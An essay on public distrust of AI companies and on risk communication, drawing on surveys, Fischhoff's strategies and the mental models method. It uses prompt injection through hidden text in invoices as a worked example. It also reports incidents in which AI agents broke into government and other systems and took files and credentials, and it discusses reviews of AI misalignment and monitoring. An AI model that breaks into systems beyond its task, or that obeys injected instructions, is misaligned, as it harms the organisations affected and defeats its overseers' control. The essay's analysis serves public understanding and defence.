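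Trust in AI companies is very low. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear, held by 64%. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, fewer than trusted governments or international bodies. Over 70% wanted the government to play a role in regulating AI, including 68% of Republicans. Anthropic's interest in the subject gives little reason to doubt these results, because it had no obvious reason to exaggerate public distrust of companies like itself.

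People also seem to worry more about how others will use AI than about what AI will do by itself. In the same survey, concern about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism was much more common than concern about AI acting on its own, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026). This fits the view that public concern is largely a judgement about who controls AI. A campaigner against superintelligence could reply that the result shows people have not understood the greater danger.

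Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) describes a similar distrust of technology executives on both sides of the Atlantic. None of these polls shows whether people distrust AI because they distrust its makers or the other way round. Someone might also come to dislike both for the same reason, such as losing a job to a chatbot.

Poor knowledge of AI is a weak explanation for the public's distrust of AI companies, because many AI experts distrust them too. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, as did 39% of those who worked for private companies. More than half of the experts also had little confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

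### What people notice and whom they hold responsible

People lack some knowledge relevant to trust. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans realistic scenarios involving an invented chatbot. In one, a user cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks for recipes without nuts. The researchers studied which kinds of failure people recognised, what harm they expected and who they thought should deal with it.

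Most participants knew about failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts. They were often unaware of problems that begin earlier, when developers choose how to collect and use data. Someone can therefore be good at using a chatbot but know little about how its developer behaves. Learning more about this would not necessarily make people more favourable to AI. A photographer might trust a company less after learning that it had trained its image generator on her pictures without asking.

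Many participants wanted the government, users and the public to share responsibility with companies for dealing with the risks. Earlier findings are mixed, partly because the questions differ. Li and colleagues cite a study by Lima and colleagues in which people overwhelmingly blamed developers or users for harm caused by algorithms. They also cite a survey by David and colleagues in which Americans assigned more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations.

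These results are compatible. Someone may blame a toy company for selling a dangerous toy but think that the government should have set the safety standard and that parents should check the label. The results complicate the argument that AI literacy programmes shift responsibility onto users, because some of the public already thinks users are partly responsible. But people cannot easily hold a developer responsible for choices they do not know it made.

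### What experts do not know about advanced AI

A programme that treats the public as ignorant needs knowledge to teach them. Experts know a great deal about how AI systems work, but they disagree about when much more capable systems will arrive and how dangerous they will be.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that forecasts AI's progress and its effect on society by 2040. The panel consists of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting competitions. In the panel's early results, the experts expected large effects by 2040 but disagreed widely about their speed and scale. Industry leaders were far more optimistic than either the experts or the public.

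Even an accurate forecast of one AI achievement may be little help in predicting others. AI could make a Nobel-level discovery in 2030 and still be worse than a good barrister at cross-examining a witness. A teacher advising a 15-year-old on careers would want to know which jobs AI will do well and when, but could not find this out by learning how language models work.

The gap between the median (5%) and the mean (16.2%) in the 2023 survey of AI researchers suggests that expert opinion on extinction is also unsettled. In AI Impacts' poll, the median answer before people read any arguments was 11%. A member of the public who gave that answer would fall between the two expert figures, and it would be odd to call her misinformed.

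The academics in Brauner and colleagues' study were much more sceptical than the German public that AI would destroy humanity within ten years. On a scale from −1 ("will not happen") to +1 ("will happen"), the academics rated this outcome at −0.76 and the public at −0.20. These ratings are not probabilities, so an academic who thought there was a 5% chance could reasonably have chosen "will not happen". The public also rated this outcome at only −0.43 for value, which suggests that some people answered carelessly or as a joke. Such answers pull the average towards zero and may make the public look more worried about extinction than it is.

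Experts cannot settle these questions by taking a sample and measuring it, as they could with the source of the caesium in Cumbria. Weather forecasters can correct their methods because they learn every day whether they were right. Nobody has a record of predicting the effects of superintelligence, and if a forecast that humanity would survive proved wrong, no one would be left to improve the next one.

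### Experts who work for AI companies

Experts at AI companies often know the most about the newest systems, and they also have an interest in what people believe about those systems. Forecasts of rapid progress can attract investors and customers. Assurances that a system is safe can help a company avoid regulation. Even warnings can help a company if they suggest that its product is very powerful, or that only a few large companies can be trusted to build it.

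People with a stake in AI can still be right about it. Staff may forecast rapid progress because they have watched it happen, or may have joined Anthropic because they already expected it. The 21-point gap between university and company experts in confidence in companies has similar possible explanations. Company employees may have seen careful safety work that outsiders have not, may be reluctant to think badly of their employer, or may have gone into industry because they already trusted it.

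University experts have interests too. Some depend on company grants or hope for company jobs, and alarming research may bring them attention. The public can allow for this by giving more weight to claims that outsiders can check. If a company announces that its model makes half as many errors in reading scans, a hospital can test the model on its own scans. The hospital can't test the chief executive's prediction that AI will cure most diseases within ten years, so it has to decide how far to believe it. An outside check will not convince everybody, because only 43% of respondents in Anthropic's survey trusted even independent experts.

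### Where the public is mistaken and where there is no expert answer

Some beliefs about AI are plainly wrong, and others only differ from what a particular expert expects. The table sorts common questions by what experts can say about them.

| Question | What experts can say |
|---|---|
| Can a chatbot invent a source that does not exist? | Yes. Anyone who thinks otherwise is mistaken. |
| How often does this hospital's software miss a fracture? | Somebody can measure it, though the public may have to rely on the hospital to publish the result. |
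| Will AI reduce the number of truck drivers? | Most AI experts in Pew's survey expected so, but it also depends on matters outside their field. |
| How quickly will AI transform work and society? | Experts disagree widely, and nobody can yet show who is right. |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | Estimates range from negligible to very high, with no agreed method for choosing between them. |
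| Would it be good if people no longer needed to work? | Experts can describe possible consequences, but have no special authority over what people should want. |

The deficit model is most plausible for the questions at the top of the table, but even there, correcting a mistake may not change someone's attitude. In the deliberative polls, people's opinions of AI changed even though they learnt little about how it works.

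On timing and extinction, people can still be wrong about what experts think. Someone who believes that no serious scientist thinks AI could wipe out humanity is mistaken, and so is someone who believes that scientists agree it will. Both could learn that researchers' estimates differ enormously. The first person might then decide that a 5% chance is intolerable, while the second is relieved that it is so low.

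## How developers and governments can communicate about advanced AI

Clear wording in a developer's announcement of a new model can correct factual mistakes, but it will do little for people who want different things from AI or distrust the company. The evidence on the deficit model supports six steps for developers and governments.

1. Decide whether the aim is to inform, warn, persuade or consult, and say so. People read a leaflet differently if they know that its sender wants their signature, and they will feel cheated if a consultation turns out to be an advertisement.
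2. Find out what people already believe and what they have to decide. Officials in Cumbria told farmers to use valley grass that the farms did not have, and one conversation could have prevented this.
3. State what is known, what is uncertain and what experts dispute. A confident forecast that fails makes the next one harder to believe.
4. Publish unfavourable facts promptly. The Cumbrian farmers were still judging the authorities by what they had hidden about a fire in 1957.
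5. Say what the audience can change. People who see a danger but no useful response may avoid the subject.
6. Judge success by whether people understand more and make better decisions. An organisation that counts only approval will treat a good objection as a failure of its message.

Persuasion is a legitimate aim. A health minister who wants AI in hospitals may argue for it, just as a campaigner may argue for a ban. But a minister who calls the argument "education" implies that people who disagree do so because they lack knowledge.

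### How risk communicators learnt to ask questions

Companies that handle dangerous chemicals or nuclear fuel faced these problems long before AI developers did. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had worked on them for about twenty years when he wrote *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (1995), which describes the field's development as a series of strategies, each of which communicators hoped would be enough on its own. The examples in the middle column apply these strategies to AI.

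| "All we have to do is..." | An AI example | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Get the numbers right | A developer tests its model carefully and tells nobody | If people start to worry about the risk, the silence looks suspicious |
| Tell them the numbers | It publishes its raw test scores | Few people can interpret them, and some think it is trying to confuse them |
| Explain the numbers | It adds forty pages of notes | Readers cannot find the few facts that matter to them |
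| Show them that they have accepted similar risks | It points out that driving to work is more dangerous | People accept risks for the sake of benefits, and the comparison looks self-serving |
| Show them that it is a good deal | It describes the benefits as well as the risks | The deal may be bad for some people, and the choice of wording can look manipulative |
| Treat them nicely | It sends a polite and well-trained speaker | Charm looks like a substitute for an answer |
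| Make them partners | It asks nurses to help plan the tests before a hospital buys the software | Partners still need accurate numbers, clear explanations and courtesy |

Fischhoff's last stage is "all of the above", because each strategy builds on the earlier ones. He admits that his history is speculative, since nobody had documented the field systematically. It is still a useful list of mistakes that sensible people make, and newcomers can avoid some of them by reading it.

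His argument for partnership is partly practical. People outside a laboratory know things about a risk that its experts do not, such as how workers actually behave on a night shift. The earlier an organisation asks them, the more it can do with the answer. If nurses mention during planning that tired staff click through every warning, the developer can redesign the warning, but after the launch the hospital will probably just give the nurses more training.

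Fischhoff writes that the best outcome of partnership is "fewer, but better conflicts". For example, once a town and a data centre company accept the same measurement of how much water the building will use, they might stop arguing about that and argue about whether the jobs are worth it.

### The mental models approach

A mental model is a person's own picture of how something works. In the mental models approach, communicators find out what that picture is before they write anything. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, in *Risk Communication*, developed the approach because communicators usually started by asking technical experts what the public should be told, then passed the draft round the office for approval.

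Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that reads a small firm's invoices and pays them. Criminals can hide instructions in an invoice, perhaps in white text on a white background, to make the agent send the money to a different account. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The developer wants to tell its customers about it.

It begins with an expert model, a diagram of everything that creates or controls the danger, with arrows showing what influences what. Here the arrows run from the hidden text to the agent obeying it, then to whether the agent can pay without asking, whether the owner checks the payment, and whether the bank can recover the money. Security staff could draw most of this diagram, but they would need a fraud investigator's help with the last part.

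The researchers then hold open interviews. The interviewer asks a florist what might go wrong if an agent paid her bills, and follows up on whatever she mentions without suggesting anything. A multiple-choice question would suggest answers to her and miss any belief the researchers had not thought of. She might worry about somebody stealing her password but not know that the agent could follow instructions written in an invoice. She might also mention that she approves payments on Friday evenings while cooking for three children. This belongs in the expert model, which was built on the assumption that owners check payments before approving them.

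The developer then surveys a larger sample to find out how common these beliefs are. Interviews and surveys usually reveal more gaps and mistakes than a short message can address, so the developer should prioritise those whose correction would change what people do. Fischhoff describes how a researcher named Merz did this for carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear an artery in the neck. Merz modelled the patient's decision and found that only a few of the possible side effects could change it. Doctors should make sure that patients understand those few, without hiding the others.

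The draft for the florist could then be short. It might tell her that an invoice can contain hidden instructions, that a strong password will not stop them, and that she can set the agent to ask her before it pays a new account. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin applied the approach to climate change and recommended messages that are truthful, brief, relevant, clear and tested.

Testing is the last stage and the easiest to skip. The developer gives the draft to other shop owners and asks them to think aloud as they read. It then asks what they would do if a regular supplier's invoice arrived with new bank details. If most would pay it, the draft has failed, even if they liked it. Small changes may not fix it. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, a review of research since 2010, found that varying a single feature of a message is unlikely to achieve the desired result.

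An owner who reads the message and stops using the agent may have understood it as well as one who changes a setting, so the developer should count both as successes. If the tests show that nobody can check payments properly on a Friday evening, the developer should make the agent ask by default instead of writing a better leaflet.

The approach can still slip into the deficit model, because it measures people's beliefs against what experts think. In the summer of 1986, the scientists advising on Cumbria could have drawn a diagram of how caesium moves through clay, but it would not have applied to the area's peaty upland soils. The interviews protect against the deficit model only if the communicator is willing to correct the experts' diagram as well as the public's beliefs.

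Experts have not agreed on a single diagram of how AI could lead to extinction or loss of control. A communicator could draw several and show where they differ, for example over whether people would notice a dangerous system in time to switch it off. Mayer and Bruine de Bruin (2014), in *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications*, adapted the mental models method for emerging technologies, so a subject's newness need not rule it out. *The Limits of Science Communication?* notes that global issues involve diverse and biased audiences, and that researchers cannot build a personal relationship with all of them. A company with a hundred million users can still afford thirty interviews in each of its main markets.

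### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials often avoid admitting uncertainty because they expect people to think less of them. Fischhoff thought this could happen at first, since people used to confident experts might mistake honesty for evasion. Morgan and Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, add that a scientist who admits ignorance may leave a gap that confusion, distrust or misinformation can fill. (This is Kara Morgan, not the Morgan who wrote the book.)

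Experiments suggest that communicators usually lose little trust by stating uncertainty if they do so precisely. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a single figure, such as one for unemployment or migration, and others read the figure with a range. The range made people see the figure as less certain, but it reduced their trust in the number and its source only slightly. Trust fell more when participants read a vague remark that the figure was uncertain.

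Sounding too certain can reduce trust later. Batteux and colleagues (2022) showed British adults either a confident or a cautious announcement about a Covid vaccine, then told them the vaccine worked less well than expected. Trust fell more among those who had read the confident version. This resembles what happened in Cumbria, although reading an announcement in an online experiment is much less serious than losing the money from selling a flock.

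These results apply best to measured quantities, such as an agent's error rate. Disagreement between experts is harder to communicate. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on uncertainty in science communication and found that error ranges tended to have a neutral or positive effect, while signs of expert disagreement tended to have a negative one. A government that reports how much researchers disagree about the risk of extinction may therefore lose some credibility. It should report the disagreement anyway, because anyone can look up the researchers' estimates, and people who later find out that the government hid the dispute will have a better reason to distrust it.

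### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was trying to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on skin medicines in Victoria. It lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. When it could not find the figures, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took internal files. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that OpenAI's models also entered three other agencies' websites that month, and that according to the company they took no records about individual patients or crimes.

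The Australian government dates the breach to 18 June, and OpenAI told the government about it on 10 September, 84 days later. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. For most of the 55 days before that, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, so it needed better monitoring rather than better communication. It then knew for at least 29 days before telling the government.

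OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). This is the first mistake on Fischhoff's list, getting the numbers right before saying anything. The agency could have started protecting itself without a complete account. One paragraph on 12 August would have let it begin deciding whether to take the portal offline, which files to check and whether to change passwords. EU data protection law normally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator, and lets it send the details later.

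OpenAI's email was better than its timing, because it described how the model had got in and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. However, OpenAI sent it to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this way of notifying the government "unacceptable". OpenAI also wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but Stanciuc's later article reports that the model stole login credentials from the Medicare portal. If OpenAI discovered this after sending the email, it should have told the agency at once. If the later report is wrong, OpenAI should correct it.

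The Australian government was slow as well. The agency took until 15 September to confirm the weakness, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the email for nine days. The public waited about two weeks. Some of the delay was reasonable, because announcing a weakness before fixing it invites other attackers. But the tabled messages also show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

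OpenAI did better once the breach was public. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised for the access and for its response, and it named all four agencies. It also promised a taskforce of local experts, none of them OpenAI employees, to propose better rules for reporting such incidents. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026), its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the breach. In these responses, OpenAI did not treat Australians' anger as a misunderstanding. Whether they restore trust will depend on how quickly OpenAI reports the next incident.

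### Anthropic's incidents and its risk report

Anthropic had similar incidents that summer and took the opposite approach, publishing an incomplete account and later correcting it. On 30 July it described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what its models did). In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, it admitted that this search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It also notified everyone affected.

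This is a good example of publishing early and marking what might change, although it was not prompt in every respect, since the fourth incident dated from January. Anthropic also found the missed transcripts only while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, so having to show its work to outsiders seems to have improved it.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, to be low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave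 much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Anthropic's reason for concluding that the risk is low matters more to the public than the word "low". Two people could both pass a quiz on what the company concluded and still expect different things. Someone who thinks safeguards are keeping the risk low will expect it to stay low, while someone who knows it is low because of the models' limits will expect it to rise as they improve, and may want to know what Anthropic will do then.

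METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Some details have to stay private, but these cuts made Anthropic look better, and nobody outside the company would have known if METR had not seen the examples.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Readers still had to rely on Anthropic's restraint, but the terms have since improved. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the company announced on 15 October that six METR staff were getting almost the same access as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic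 could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether they affected the findings. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. It also thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The Risk Report has sections on its own limitations and discloses embarrassing mistakes. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Few companies in any industry publish so much that reflects badly on them. But the report is 186 pages long, and the mistakes are in section 5. Specialists can use that detail, but other readers need a one-page summary of the conclusion, the reason for it and METR's main objections. The summary should also use numbers where possible. The report's claim that a certain kind of catastrophic harm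 is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" could mean 55% to one reader and 85% to another.

### What can stay secret

Publishing some facts about advanced AI would help attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI faced this problem in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), after finding weaknesses in cryptography, the methods that keep messages and payments private. The companies had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

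The companies were right to admit that the weaknesses exist and to withhold the details. But a bank customer cannot check whether "no immediate threat" is true, and the companies have an obvious interest in her believing it. Independent cryptographers could examine the findings in confidence and publish their own judgement of the danger. The companies could also commit to a date for their next announcement and tell her whether she should do anything, even if that is only to install software updates as usual.

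The US government has little excuse for withholding basic information about its framework for testing AI models. Under an executive order of June 2026, it set out to create a voluntary framework for examining the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not release information about it. They have good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them. But they could publish who does the testing, which dangers the testers look for and what happens when a model does badly without helping anyone cheat.

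A government that says nothing is not trying to educate anyone, so its silence does not fit the deficit model in the usual way. But such a government is also unlikely to learn from outsiders, who cannot point out a missing test if they don't know what the tests cover. And if officials find and fix a dangerous fault in a model but don't disclose it, the public has no reason to give them credit.

### Rewriting a reassurance

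Imagine that a developer is about to release an agent that can use a customer's email and bank card. Its first draft of an announcement reads:

> Some people are nervous about AI agents because they haven't seen how carefully we test them. Our new agent has completed 10,000 safety tests. Once you know the facts, you can use it with complete confidence.

This draft shows all four signs of the deficit model. It also leaves out what happened in the tests. A better version would be:

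> Our new agent can send emails and spend money for you. In 10,000 tests, it took 12 actions the user had not authorised, three of which were purchases. We designed the tests ourselves, and we don't know how often this will happen in ordinary use. An outside laboratory is repeating them and will publish its results in March, whatever they are. The agent will ask you before every purchase unless you turn this off. You can use the red button to report anything it does that you didn't want. We will publish the number of reports every month, and if unauthorised purchases are more common than in our tests, we will switch off purchasing until we have fixed the problem.

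People still learn something new from the second announcement. It contains no claim about why anyone is nervous and no prediction that they will stop. The company has also said what would make it change the product. These promises have to be true. If nobody reads the reports from the red button, the second announcement is worse than the first, because it has misled people about whether they are being heard.

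The rewrite is longer, and some customers will stop reading at the number 12. The developer should test it like any other draft, by asking readers what they would do if the agent proposed to buy a flight for them. It may find it can cut half the words, but it should not cut the 12 failures just because they make the product less attractive.

### Asking the public what it wants

Consultation suits questions that experts cannot settle, such as what an AI system should refuse to do. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot's behaviour and vote on each other's suggestions. Around half of the ideas in the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. The public's list put more emphasis on impartial information and on accessibility for disabled people.

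Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's rules and another on its own rules. The two were about equally good at language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories. When the company released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, so the consultation changed a product, though only slightly. Anthropic had asked how a chatbot should behave, but not harder questions such as whether to build more powerful models and how fast.

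A British consultation had a larger effect. In December 2024 the government asked for views on its preferred option, which was to let AI developers train their models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. It received more than 11,500 responses. Among people who used the online questionnaire, 3% supported this option and 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

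The respondents were not a representative sample, since writers and musicians had far more reason to reply than most people. Ministers were also facing a campaign by famous artists and a series of defeats in the House of Lords, so the responses may not have been what changed their minds. But unlike in many consultations, the government had stated its own view in advance, so everybody could see when that view changed.

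A consultation becomes persuasion when no answer could affect the decision. For example, a company might invite residents to discuss its data centre after signing the building contract, hoping they will feel better about it once they have spoken. It can avoid misleading them by announcing beforehand what is still undecided and who will decide. Afterwards it should publish what it did and did not change, and why. If the site is fixed but the cooling system is not, residents may still want to talk about cooling, and anyone who objects to the site will know to go to the council instead.

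The same applies to the deliberative polls on AI glasses that Stanford ran with Meta, in which most participants opposed glasses that automatically determine when to record. Meta does not have to follow the polls, but if it later sells such glasses, it should give the participants a reason. "They did not understand the product" would be a poor reason, because the participants had spent hours discussing it.

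### Emergencies and commercial interests

A developer has no time for thirty interviews in an emergency, but it can do most of the preparation beforehand. A company whose agents can spend money can draft a warning and test whether people can follow it. If it then learns that criminals are using its agent to empty bank accounts, it should tell customers to disconnect the agent, explain how, and say when it will give its next update. After the emergency, it should ask customers what they found confusing and whether they want to keep using the agent at all.

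Commercial interest is a harder problem to solve, because it affects what a company investigates as well as what it publishes. A developer that reports its own failures may lose customers to one that does not look for its own. Asking individual staff to be honest will not remove this pressure.

Companies could reduce the pressure by making commitments before they know the results. A developer might promise to report every break-in by its agents to the affected organisation within three days, and to publish the total every quarter, however high it is. Under METR's new terms with Anthropic, the company similarly gave up its veto before it knew what METR would find. But Anthropic still decides whether to invite METR in. A law requiring the same reports from every developer would remove that choice and stop companies that report honestly from losing business to those that keep quiet.
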